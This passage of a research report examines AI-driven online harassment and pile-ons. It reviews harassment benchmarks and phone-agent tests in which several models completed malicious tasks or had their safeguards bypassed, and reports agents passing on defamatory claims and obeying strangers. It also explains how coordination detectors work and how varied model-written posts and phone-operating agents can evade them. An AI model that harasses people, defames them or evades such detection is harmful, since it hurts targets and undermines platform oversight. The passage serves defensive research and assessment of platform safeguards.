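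Gemini's safeguards were weaker than the table suggests. In three other set-ups that left the model unchanged, its success rate was between 81% and almost 100%, while Llama's stayed around 60%. Padhi and colleagues conclude that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are more vulnerable over several turns. A comparison of two models of different sizes can't establish that, and the ordinary Gemini harassed less often than the ordinary Llama.

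Insults and other hostile language were the most common kinds of abuse. Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on preventing sexual and racial abuse, leaving plain insults less restricted. Their results support this for abuse about race, culture or sexuality, which rose from 9% of Llama's conversations to 41% without safeguards. But sexual harassment rose only from 0.5% to 1.3%. If safeguards had been preventing it, it should have risen much more, so the test scenarios probably did little to elicit it. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the sexual abuse that women in public life often receive.

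*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents will use tools to carry out malicious tasks. Its 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations, cover 11 categories, including harassment, fraud and cybercrime. The benchmark measures whether agents refuse and whether agents with bypassed safeguards can still complete multi-step tasks. Leading models complied surprisingly often even without attempts to bypass their safeguards, and those with bypassed safeguards kept their abilities. These main findings combine all 11 categories, so they are only indirect evidence about harassment.

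### Harassment through a real phone

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Their agents operated a phone by reading the screen, tapping and typing. The researchers wrote 1,381 tasks for 27 commercial apps and based them on real violations of laws and regulations. Harassment was the largest category and included threats, insults and the publication of private information. When agents ran on a phone, a person had to approve each step and blocked the last one, such as tapping "send", so no target received anything.

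| Model | Harassment tasks refused at the first step | Tasks of all kinds completed on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | not tested |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 11.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 96% |

The last column comes from 50 tasks and mixes harassment with other violations, including scams and posts against marriage. Such posts are legal in many countries. GPT-5.4 probably refuses to harass more often than the first column shows, because it often started a task and refused partway through. It refused 38% of all tasks at the first step but 76% of the 50 tasks on a phone.

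GUI-Owl and AutoGLM-Phone, open models that an operator can run on a single consumer graphics card, did not refuse any instructions. But when Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl to judge the instructions instead of carrying them out, it classified 68.8% as harmful. They also found that neurons linked to safety were much less active when the model treated an instruction as a task. A model's answers to questions about harassment may therefore poorly predict what it does when it controls a phone.

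GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task on average, while people took 78. At that speed, one phone running all day could attempt about 1,480 tasks and complete roughly 1,160 if no app blocked the account. Apps would probably block many accounts that behaved this way, but the researchers did not test how quickly.

Agents were worse at mass reporting and fake reviews, which require working through several menus. In a stricter test that required following one recorded route exactly, AutoGLM-Phone completed only 13.9% of these tasks. Operations that attack people through false complaints, as the Chinese one did to Hui Bo, may therefore need human staff for longer than those that only post insults. But refusals offer less protection here, because a single complaint looks harmless.

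The large differences between models mean that an operator whom GPT-5.4 refuses can simply download GUI-Owl.

### What developers report about their newer models

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two configurations. When testers sent single harmful requests directly to the model, 94.67% of its responses were harmless. On Anthropic's chat site, where the model also receives safety instructions, 99.53% were harmless. The failure rate was about 11 times as high without those instructions. Operators who build agents usually connect to the model directly, so the higher failure rate is the more relevant one for agents. Anthropic ran both tests without some of the monitoring it uses in practice, so real failure rates may be lower.

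Those percentages combine 16 policy areas, so they don't show how the model handles harassment specifically. A new test of influence operations is more relevant. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Some scenarios involve profiling dissidents and activists or creating networks of fictitious citizens, and even partial help counts as a failure. In one example, the model helped with ordinary campaign messages but declined to write the posting schedule or the fictional account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. An operator could still use the messages, but would have to organise the accounts some other way.

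Anthropic has also tested whether its models could run an influence campaign as agents. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the company's April 2026 results, the fully trained Claude Mythos Preview refused both test scenarios from the start. The assessment also found that the model would have needed substantial human direction to run a campaign and couldn't effectively manage a network of personas alone.

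By September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test no longer distinguished between strong models and used simulated targets instead of people. Models may well have become better at manipulation between April and September, but the test didn't measure how effective a manipulation campaign would be against real users.

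OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful agent tasks, such as fraud and planning violent attacks, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a mildly encouraging sign for preventing harassment too, but Sun and colleagues found that models can treat categories of harm very differently. Refusals also don't always stop real operations. The one against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

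### Agents that spread accusations to one another

In most of these tests, a person asked the AI to cause harm. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents much more freedom for their paper *Agents of Chaos*. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as MJ Rathbun, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave.

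Shapira and colleagues list "agent-to-agent libelous sharing", in which agents passed on defamatory claims, among the failures they found. An accusation could therefore spread between agents without each owner choosing to repeat it. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it would when nobody is provoking the agents.

Some agents also obeyed people who were not their owners. This would make it harder to hold an owner liable for harassment, because a stranger might have given the order. However, the agents rarely worked independently for long, and usually asked for instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. So MJ Rathbun's long unsupervised run may have depended on its particular set-up as much as on OpenClaw itself.

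### How ten agents worked as a team

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a political campaign on a social network of 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operatives instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, and 20 of these agents were sympathetic to the campaign.

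The researchers compared three conditions, each with three runs of 50 rounds. In the first, the operatives knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and suggested strategies, from which a separate agent selected the five most common.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
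| Share of operatives' reposts that were of teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of operatives' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity in what operatives reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per operative's post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average size of a cascade started by an operative | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing one's teammates worked almost as well as joint planning. But the operatives already showed most of this coordination when they knew only their goal. In that case, 82% of their reposts were of teammates. Random reposting would have produced about 18%, since nine of the other 49 agents were teammates. The difference probably arose because the operatives recognised and liked messages that served their own goal.

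The extra coordination among known teammates is also less spontaneous than the study suggests. Its main text says that the operatives received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix says that the prompt naming their teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". Part of the rise from 82% to 96% may have come from agents following those instructions.

Joint planning increased reposts by ordinary agents by about 59%. It did not increase their comments or attract a more varied audience, and the average cascade grew by only 19%. The simulation included no attacks, but if agents behaved similarly in a harassment campaign, they would mainly repeat and repost one another's accusations. That could make an attack look popular, though people might not join it.

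### Whether agents pick up hostility from one another

Chirper.ai is a social network whose users are all AI agents. A person gives each agent a personality, and the agent decides for itself whether to post, reply or follow. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, studied whether agents there became more toxic after exposure to toxic posts. They counted an agent as exposed to a post when the agent had commented on it.

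Agents were more likely to write a toxic comment under a toxic post, and repeated exposure increased the probability further. But a substantial fraction of toxic comments appeared under posts that weren't toxic. The number of toxic posts an agent had commented on was enough to predict accurately whether it would ever write something toxic.

This is consistent with agents learning hostility from one another, but there are two simpler explanations. An agent with an aggressive personality might both seek out toxic posts and write toxic comments, and an agent that comments more often has more chances to do both. An experimenter could separate these effects by randomly assigning identical agents to feeds with more or fewer toxic posts.

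*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) provides some evidence that agents on Chirper influence one another. It covers 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Connected agents' posts became much more alike over a year, including those of agents that started without a personality description. However, the similarity was in content generally, not specifically in hostility.

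*Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) found that over 97% of the content from Chirper's agents was non-toxic, and that a small share of accounts produced a considerable amount of the toxic content. Hashemi and Macy, using later data, found that most toxic content came from moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones. The studies covered different periods, which might explain the disagreement. Agents in the later data averaged about 220 posts each, but only 31% had posted something toxic even once.

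Hashemi and Macy also tested a prompt reminding agents to consider whether a post would do harm, and estimate that it could reduce harmful activity by up to 42%. The reminder might help a well-meaning operator whose agent would otherwise get into a quarrel, but someone who wants an agent to harass people would leave it out.

### Why people may behave differently

In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, more than 80% of the sympathetic agents adopted the campaign's hashtag after seeing it in no more than ten posts. On Digg, little more than 1.3% of users voted for a story even after several friends had. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to make the simulation a poor source for a realistic joining rate. Part of the gap comes from the simulation's design, because a random draw with a threshold of 0.5 decided which actions agents took, whereas most people ignore most of what they see.

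All 50 agents ran on the same model, so the operatives may have written the kind of post that the ordinary agents were inclined to repeat. Real users are more varied, and they also get bored, worry about what friends or employers will think, and sometimes feel sorry for a target. The network was also small, and each agent could receive up to 100 recommended posts per round, so almost all of them could soon encounter the campaign.

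Chirper is much larger but has the same basic problem, since no people take part. Its agents have no offline reputations to lose. A language model also tends to match the style of the text it has just received, so its replies to toxic posts could be toxic without anything like anger or a wish to fit in. These experiments are better evidence of how agents behave in an attack, such as how accounts under one operator support one another, than of how many people would join.

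### The forecast of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, combines findings like these with a forecast. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

Most of the article concerns political influence, but it also predicts "coordinated synthetic harassment" of politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers and journalists. Thousands of personas would send tailored abuse and adjust it to the target's responses. The attack would look spontaneous to outsiders. The target might withdraw from public life before a monitoring team could establish that software was responsible.

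The article describes its pathways to harm as "conditional claims" that may or may not come true. It also reports some findings about past events.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| During Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | Observed |
| Language models can change deeply held beliefs | Observed in laboratory studies |
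| One adversary could run thousands of coordinated personas | Projection |
| Swarms could harass a target and adapt to the target's replies | Projection |
| Agents could mobilise people from the edge of a network | Projection |
| Swarms could run millions of small tests to improve their messages | Projection |

Experiments already support parts of the harassment forecast. Padhi and colleagues' agents kept up abuse over several turns, and Orlando and colleagues' operatives supported one another. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 used a person's profile and past posts to write a tailored scam message, which is close to what personalised abuse would require. But nobody has shown thousands of agents doing all of this to one real person. Unless people joined in, such a swarm would be staffed harassment rather than a cascade.

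The article suggests that agents could work from the edge of a network because early mobilisation often begins there. This point is about political action, but it could also apply to pile-ons. Accounts with few followers could repeat an accusation in small communities until a hub noticed it. One hub would be enough, so the agents would not have to build large audiences of their own.

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* partly tests how much an account's position matters. The researchers used retweet networks from state-backed campaigns to simulate how far a message would spread from the real coordinated accounts, from the same number of highly central accounts, and from random ones. In several campaigns, the message spread at least as far from the coordinated accounts as from the central ones. But in a separate analysis of 49,331 cascades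 from Britain's 2019 election, coordinated accounts had little influence.

The successful campaigns' accounts may have been near the centre of these particular networks, so their success doesn't show that the edge is a good place to start. In the Spanish network, for example, 140 of the 275 accounts belonged to the operation. The simulation also assumed that every user was equally likely to pass a message on, which means it tests only the effect of position and not whether anyone found the message convincing.

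### How detectors find coordinated accounts

Most detectors look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. For the British election data, researchers selected influential users, measured how similar each pair was, and linked the pairs into a network. They then removed weak links and grouped the accounts that remained. A later study kept only users connected by the top 1% of similarity scores.

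A common measure is cosine similarity. In its simplest form, for the posts that two accounts have shared, it is:

similarity = posts both accounts shared ÷ √(posts A shared × posts B shared)

If two accounts each shared ten posts and had eight in common, their similarity is 8 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.8. With only two in common, it is 0.2. Detectors often give less weight to popular posts, because two strangers could easily share the same viral joke. To compare text, software converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and applies the general version of the same formula.

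A rule that keeps the top 1% of links will always keep some links, even if nobody in the group coordinated, so genuine participants in a pile-on can easily look coordinated.

Varied, model-written posts weaken these detectors by making accounts less similar, especially if each account makes a different accusation. According to the *Science* article, agents could also post at irregular times and use realistic profile pictures, which would remove other clues.

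In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the operatives were easy to tell apart from ordinary agents. Their posts had a similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.62 for the others, and they reposted the same material about three times as consistently. Hashemi and Macy also found that posts by Chirper's agents became easier to distinguish from human posts over time. Neither result shows that detectors would catch a careful operator, because none of these agents had instructions to avoid detection. The operatives also shared one model and one hashtag, which would make their posts similar anyway.

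Platforms can use other evidence, such as when accounts were created, but agents can make some of that less reliable too. Websites often recognise automation from traces that a controlled browser leaves. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent operating a phone app doesn't leave these traces, because it taps the screen like any other user.

### The defences the article proposes

The *Science* article does not expect detection to stop every swarm. It aims to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered, and proposes several measures:

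- Platforms would search continuously for unusual coordination, and outsiders would audit the results.
- Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm.
- Researchers would test detectors against simulated swarms before real ones appeared.
- Platforms would strengthen proof of identity, for example by letting people verify that they are human while posting anonymously.
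- An "AI Influence Observatory" would connect researchers and civil groups so that they could share evidence.
- Platforms would stop paying for engagement produced by swarms.

The article reports no trials of these measures against harassment. The shield is probably the most useful to a target because it could hide abuse without waiting for the platform to ban anyone. It would still miss convincing agents and could hide real supporters' messages. The article warns that swarms could also manipulate the shields by falsely reporting their opponents.

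Stronger identity checks would make it harder to create thousands of personas, just as phone verification should have made Twitch bots more expensive. The article acknowledges that many people lack identification documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers, who are among the likely targets, may also need anonymity to speak safely. Verification that keeps names private would reduce the risk to them, if they trust whoever holds the records.

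The article also considers defensive agents that would post clearly labelled counter-messages, but calls them perhaps the most dangerous option because governments could use them to suppress dissent. It recommends independent oversight and would let the agents act only after someone has verified manipulation. That condition makes sense for political propaganda, but in a pile-on that lasts an afternoon, verification could easily take longer than the attack.

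## Platform trials of prompts, reply limits, filters and counterspeech

Most proposed defences against AI swarms are untested, but researchers have run randomised trials of simpler measures on real social media users. Nearly all of these trials concern offensive or hateful posts in general, so the results may not fully apply to an attack on one person. Some measures shrink a pile-on by reducing how many people see the attack or join it, while others only shield the target from messages already sent.

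### Twitter's prompt before offensive replies

The largest trial, reported by Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) in *Reconsidering Tweets*, enrolled 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks in early 2021. Users entered the trial when they first wrote a reply in English that Twitter's software classified as offensive. Half of them, chosen at random, then saw a prompt that displayed the reply and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway, while the other half saw no prompt.

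Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37 were less offensive, 60 were about as offensive (often with asterisks added to a swear word) and three were more offensive.

Over the six weeks, users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. Their total number of replies did not fall, so the prompts don't seem to have silenced people. Part of the reduction came from users who drafted fewer offensive replies after seeing a prompt. About 13% fewer of them drafted five or more during the trial.

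The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each effect contributed. Users in the prompt group saw about 1.94 prompts each and cancelled the reply or made it inoffensive about 16% of the time, which removed 0.31 offensive replies per user. They also drafted about 0.12 fewer replies each that qualified for a prompt. The two effects add up to 0.43, close to the measured difference of 0.40, so nearly three-quarters of the reduction came from users cancelling or revising replies after a prompt.

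In the earlier example, a hub's accusation led to 2,000 participants with R at 0.5. If a prompt cut the joining rate by 6.4%, the total would fall by 12%, to about 1,760. With R at 0.1, it would fall by only about 7%.

The effect on a real pile-on could be smaller, because the software looks for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. Someone who sarcastically asks a target's employer for a comment would probably see no prompt. Katsaros and colleagues also designed the prompt for people who post in anger and may regret it, but many participants in a pile-on think they are doing the right thing. The effect could also be larger, because users were most likely to cancel or revise a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and many participants in a pile-on write only once. Users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, so the effect might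 fade if a platform kept the same prompt for years. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study.

Some AI agents would never see a prompt like this because they post through a programming interface rather than the app. An agent that operates a phone would see it but could tap "send" anyway. The prompt, like the reminder that Hashemi and Macy tested on Chirper, might still restrain an agent that has drifted into a quarrel, but probably not one whose operator ordered the attack.

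### Videos that reach people in advance

Platforms can also try to influence people before an offensive post appears. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* tested 42-second videos by Nigerian celebrities, using X's advertising system to show them to people who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. The trial covered 73,136 users and ran for 20 weeks. X delivered at least one video to 45.8% of the treatment group.

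Hateful posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group as a whole, which implies a fall of about 5.5% among the users who received a video. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted through the next four months, longer than any other effect described here. But the treatment group's total posts fell by 4.6%, so the videos may have reduced hateful posts only by making people use X less, which would still benefit targets. The videos had no clear effect on the users whose posts had contained the most hate.

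A campaign like this would need a general message about joining attacks on strangers, because nobody can record a video about a specific pile-on before it starts. It would work only on people, since an agent that fetches posts through a tool wouldn't watch the advertisement. An operator who watched it could still leave the agent's instructions unchanged.

### Rebukes from other users

Counterspeech means replies that challenge an attack or support its target. For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), one of the first field experiments on counterspeech, Munger identified 242 white men on Twitter who had used a racist slur against another user. He replied to a random selection of them from accounts he controlled, asking them to remember that harassment hurts real people. Some accounts had a cartoon picture of a white man, and others had the same picture with darker skin. Some had no more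 than ten followers, and others had at least 500, which Munger had bought.

Only the rebukes from white accounts with at least 500 followers clearly worked. In the first week, men who received them used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than men who received no reply. Over a month the difference shrank to 0.11, and by two months there was no clear effect. Black accounts with just as many followers had no significant effect. Among users who showed their real name or face, a rebuke from a black account with few followers was followed by more slurs. Each group had only about 50 men, so the exact differences between groups are unreliable.

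If the result holds for pile-ons, the people best placed to stop one are those the crowd already respects, often the hub. A stranger who defends the target lacks that respect, as Munger's less successful accounts did. But a hub that started an attack may have little desire to stop it.

Three larger trials compared different messages. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) tested appeals to empathy, warnings that friends and family could see the post, and humorous animal pictures with captions such as "It's time to stop tweeting". *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) compared standard appeals and warnings with versions that a language model wrote for each post. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) tested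 three ways of getting senders to see the other side's point of view, such as asking them to recall being attacked online themselves. The table compares each message with sending no reply.

| Trial and message | Sample in the whole trial | Follow-up | Deletion of the original post | Later hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues, empathy | 1,350 users | Four weeks | 8.4 percentage points more often | 1.3 fewer per user |
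| Bär and colleagues, standard warning | 2,664 users | Two weeks | No clear change | 1.0 fewer per user |
| Bär and colleagues, standard empathy | 2,664 users | Two weeks | 2.6 points less often | No clear change |
| Bär and colleagues, AI-written empathy | 2,664 users | Two weeks | 2.9 points less often | No clear change |
| Gennaro and colleagues, other perspectives | 2,102 posts | Four weeks | 8.7%, up from 5.1% | No clear change |

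Hangartner and colleagues found that messages appealing to empathy worked and warnings did not, while Bär and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Bär and colleagues suggest that users feared fewer consequences because X had become more hostile by 2024. Chance could also explain some of the disagreement, since each trial tested several messages on several outcomes. After adjustment for multiple testing, none of Hangartner and colleagues' individual results for empathy reached the usual 5% significance threshold, although a joint test of four outcomes did. A rebuke probably persuades a few people to delete a post in some circumstances, but no type of message has worked reliably.

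For the target of a pile-on, whether an abusive post is deleted matters more than how its sender behaves over the next month. Most of the accounts that abused Carole Cadwalladr did so only once, so improving their later tweets would have spared her very little. Deletion can also keep other people from seeing an attack, if it happens early enough. Munger, Hangartner and Gennaro all replied within 24 hours, but that may be too late, because the hateful Bluesky posts Huang studied received at least half of their reposts within a day.

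Gennaro and colleagues also found that hateful posts got an average of 0.91 likes when they received one of the perspective messages, compared with 1.98 when they received no reply. The researchers counted deleted posts as having no likes, but deletions rose by less than four percentage points, so they probably explain only a small part of the drop. If the messages do discourage onlookers from engaging, counterspeech could lower R even when it fails to persuade the sender. However, the drop in likes just misses the 5% significance threshold after adjustment for multiple tests, and the drop in retweets wasn't statistically significant.

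Counterspeech can also draw abuse to the person who writes it, so a volunteer who defends the target of a pile-on could easily become the next target. Senders replied to the researchers' accounts 418 times. They apologised in 13 of those replies, and in 180 they repeated the hateful message or attacked the account.

### Counterspeech written by a language model

A language model can write to 2,000 participants in an afternoon, which a person can't do. Bär and colleagues tested counterspeech written by Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024. Users who received an AI-written warning later wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than users who received a standard warning. AI-written appeals to empathy were also followed by a larger rise in toxicity than standard appeals.

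The title's suggestion that AI "may backfire" depends partly on what the AI-written messages are compared with. They did not significantly increase hateful posts or toxicity compared with no reply. They did worse mainly when compared with standard messages, although the AI-written appeals to empathy did make users less likely to delete the original post. Bär and colleagues think users may have recognised the text as machine-written and resented it.

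Newer systems might do better. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) compares ways of fitting a reply to the user's profile, the conversation and the community's norms, and measures how good people think the replies are. Its results are compatible with the field trial's, because people can rate a reply as persuasive without changing their own behaviour. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, so a new field trial could turn out differently.

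Counterspeech has no effect on a simple bot that never reads replies, but if an agent reads them, a rebuke becomes part of the text it works from and can affect what it does next. The agent MJ Rathbun apologised after people complained, although its operator had also told it to be more professional. An operator who wants the attack to continue can instruct the agent to ignore criticism. Angry rebukes could even prolong the exchange if the agent answers in the same tone.

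### Public and private support for the target

Supporters can also address the target instead of the attackers. Ferrali and Larreguy (2024), in *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings*, analysed a trial of 391 harassers and 1,020 targets that a non-profit ran on Twitter in 2023. They do not name the country, where courts have jailed people for posts against the government.

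The organisation picked one abusive post for each pair of harasser and target. For some pairs, it reported the post to Twitter and then replied publicly, condemning the harassment and telling the target that they were not alone. For others, it also reported the post but sent the message of support to the target privately, and for the rest it did nothing.

Neither approach affected the harassers, who sent about as many posts to their targets as before, in equally toxic language. Twitter responded that the reported posts were not harassment, and every harasser's account remained active. The targets, however, seemed to react. Those given public support posted about 13% less, while those given private support posted about 19% more. Each change could be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups' overall activity was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Only 97 targets received private messages,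 so the estimate for them is fairly imprecise.

Followers also became more cautious, and targets who received public support got 25% fewer likes and 26% fewer replies. Ferrali and Larreguy think both the targets and their followers feared retaliation, because a public defence drew attention to them. This fear may be weaker in a democracy. Ferrali and Larreguy cite an earlier study in which Jiménez Durán randomly reported hateful posts in a democratic country. Those reports led Twitter to remove more posts, and the targets became more active, but the harassers did not change their behaviour there either.

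Many of the harassers' accounts had hardly any followers and no identifiable owner, and Ferrali and Larreguy suspect that government agents ran some of them. The trial is therefore the closest of these to a test of counterspeech against an organised operation like the Chinese one. Appealing to shame won't work on someone who runs an account as a job, whether a person or a language model writes the posts. Private support doesn't depend on changing the attackers, and unlike a public rebuttal, it doesn't risk showing the accusation to more people.

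### Whether one dissenting reply changes onlookers' minds

The experiments on onlookers provide weaker evidence, because most ask people what they think instead of recording what they do. In *When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified* (Blackwell, Chen and colleagues, 2018), participants read a tweet telling a woman to kill herself. In the first experiment, with 160 participants, some also read that she had stolen money from an elderly couple. Those who did considered the abuse more deserved and more justified, but not more appropriate. Whether she had stolen $100 or $10,000 made no significant difference.

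The second experiment, with 432 people, more closely resembled a pile-on. Everyone read about the theft and saw the abusive tweet. Some saw the tweet alone, some saw it with five replies that agreed, and some saw it with those five replies and one that disagreed. Compared with people who saw the tweet alone, the last group rated the abuse about 0.7 points less deserved and about 0.5 points less justified on a seven-point scale.

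Blackwell and colleagues conclude that bystanders who intervene may help prevent pile-ons. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dissenting reply, because the group that saw it had also seen five people attack Sarah. Sawaoka and Monin found that a crowd of critics can itself create sympathy. The five hostile replies had no significant effect alone but could still account for part of the difference. Directly comparing the groups with and without the dissenting reply would separate the two effects.

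It is also unclear whether a change of opinion would alter anyone's behaviour. Participants who saw the dissenting reply were no more willing to call out the abuse, and most people in the two experiments said they would do nothing. In *Tackling hate speech online*, an experiment with 250 British adults, counterspeech had no overall effect on how people said they would respond to hate, though replies that changed the subject made them more inclined to ignore it.

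*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* covers more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter. The least hate followed replies that simply gave an opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. However, the researchers did not assign the replies at random. People may be more likely to write calm replies in discussions that are already calm, and matching similar discussions can only partly correct for that.

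Attackers could use AI-run accounts to influence onlookers as easily as defenders could. If one dissenting reply makes an attack look less deserved, an attacker could add agents that answer every dissenter. A well-meaning organisation could have agents write the dissent, but people who found out might trust real supporters less.

### Limits on replies, quotes and posting speed

A platform can also change what participants can do, without having to persuade anyone. None of the trials above tested reply limits, detachable quotes or slower posting, so the table below relies on the branching model and on what earlier cases showed about participants.

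| Measure | What it does in a pile-on | Against a human crowd | Against AI-run accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply limits | Shrinks the part of the cascade under the target's own posts | People can quote the post or write their own | Agents can do the same, probably faster |
| Detachable quotes | Breaks the link from a hostile quote to the target | Some people won't bother to search for the target | An agent with a search tool will |
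| A posting limit per account | Reduces repeat messages | Little effect on people who write once | Strong against one busy account, weak against thousands |
| A delay on replies to someone under attack | Slows the cascade | Gives people time to calm down or lose interest | An agent can wait |
| Lower ranking | Shrinks the audience | Works whatever the participants intend | Works unless agents can push the ranking back up |

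Twitter introduced reply limits in 2020, letting authors choose who could reply to a post. In 2021 Instagram added a setting that temporarily hides comments and message requests from people who don't follow the account or only recently followed it. These settings let a target close the thread in which strangers would read and copy one another's attacks. But they also shut out supporters, and people usually turn them on after the first wave of attacks.

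Reply limits don't stop someone from quoting the target to a hostile audience. In August 2024, Bluesky introduced a feature that lets users detach their post from someone else's quote. The hub's followers can still read its comment but can't click through to the target, which could lower the joining rate. A hub can post a screenshot instead, but its followers still have to search for the account.

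Limits on posting speed seem a natural defence against agents because they don't rely on shame. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured, one phone running GUI-Owl could complete about 1,160 tasks a day. If an app allowed each account to send 20 replies a day to strangers, the operator would need 58 accounts to send that many replies. This would raise the operator's costs, especially where each account requires a phone number. The limit would not have affected most of the Twitch raids, in which dozens of bots posted once each, and it would barely affect a human crowd.

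A limit based on how many messages the target receives would avoid this problem. A platform could hold replies from strangers whenever somebody who normally gets ten a day suddenly gets a thousand. Neither people nor agents could get around the limit by using more accounts. But this would also delay ordinary mass criticism, so the platform might want to exempt officials or let each user decide whether to turn the limit on.

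In its November 2025 guidance on women and girls, Ofcom asks platforms to consider limiting posting volume to help prevent mass abuse in pile-ons. It also recommends tools that let a target block or mute many accounts at once, report several posts together and track those reports. Posting limits could make a pile-on smaller, while the other tools mainly reduce the target's work in dealing with it. These are good-practice suggestions, so a platform can decline them without breaking the law.

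### Changing how many people see an attack

The Nigerian trial contains some indirect evidence about ranking. Its researchers looked at 400 accounts outside the trial that participants had often reposted. People who were also outside the trial, and had never been eligible to see the videos, reposted an account's hateful posts about 2% less for each additional percentage point of its audience that the researchers had assigned to the videos. The researchers think X's ranking system responded to the drop in engagement by showing the posts to fewer users.

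The trial's most striking estimate, a reduction of over 50% in hateful reposts, is an extrapolation. It comes from multiplying the 2% effect by the average share of the audience in the treatment group, which assumes that the effect stays proportional at much higher exposure. The 2% effect itself narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it appeared only for accounts that posted relatively little.

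Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Huang also suspected that Bluesky's feeds had helped hateful posts to spread. Platforms could therefore try to reduce a pile-on's audience. In the worked example, halving the audience for a hub's accusation would cut the first wave from 1,000 to 500 and the total from 2,000 to 1,000. Halving every participant's audience as well would cut R to 0.25 and the total to about 670.

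Ranking posts lower doesn't depend on what participants think or feel, so it should work against agents as well as people. Agents could try to reverse it by reposting one another, as the operatives did in Orlando and colleagues' study. A ranking system would therefore have to give less weight to engagement from new or closely connected accounts. Platforms would also have to decide which posts count as part of an attack, and a mistake could hide legitimate criticism of someone powerful.

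### Filters and shared blocklists

Filters and blocklists mainly shield the target. In a quarantine, the platform puts suspected abuse in a separate folder that the target or a trusted friend can open later. This spares the target from reading every message as it arrives and preserves evidence for the police. But it doesn't change what other people see, so the cascade can keep growing in public.

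In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can find harassment in private messages. Twenty-six American teenagers, some of them at risk of suicide, had donated their Instagram conversations. Human reviewers found harassment in 40 of the 7,525 messages in the test. The model caught 24 of those 40 and flagged 109 harmless messages, so only 18% of its flags were correct.

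The same filter's flags would be correct much more often during a pile-on, because far more of the messages would be abusive. Suppose a target receives 1,000 messages, half of them abusive. With the same error rates, the filter would catch 300 of the 500 abusive messages and wrongly quarantine only about seven of the others, so nearly 98% of its flags would be correct. The target would still see 200 abusive messages. The real error rates could differ, since strangers may be more explicit than classmates, but a pile-on also contains many mild remarks that no filter would flag individually.

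A filter can work without detecting whether a person or an agent wrote a message. Agents could get past it by avoiding insults, for example by sending hundreds of polite questions about an invented scandal. A filter that also counted how many strangers were raising the same subject might catch those questions.

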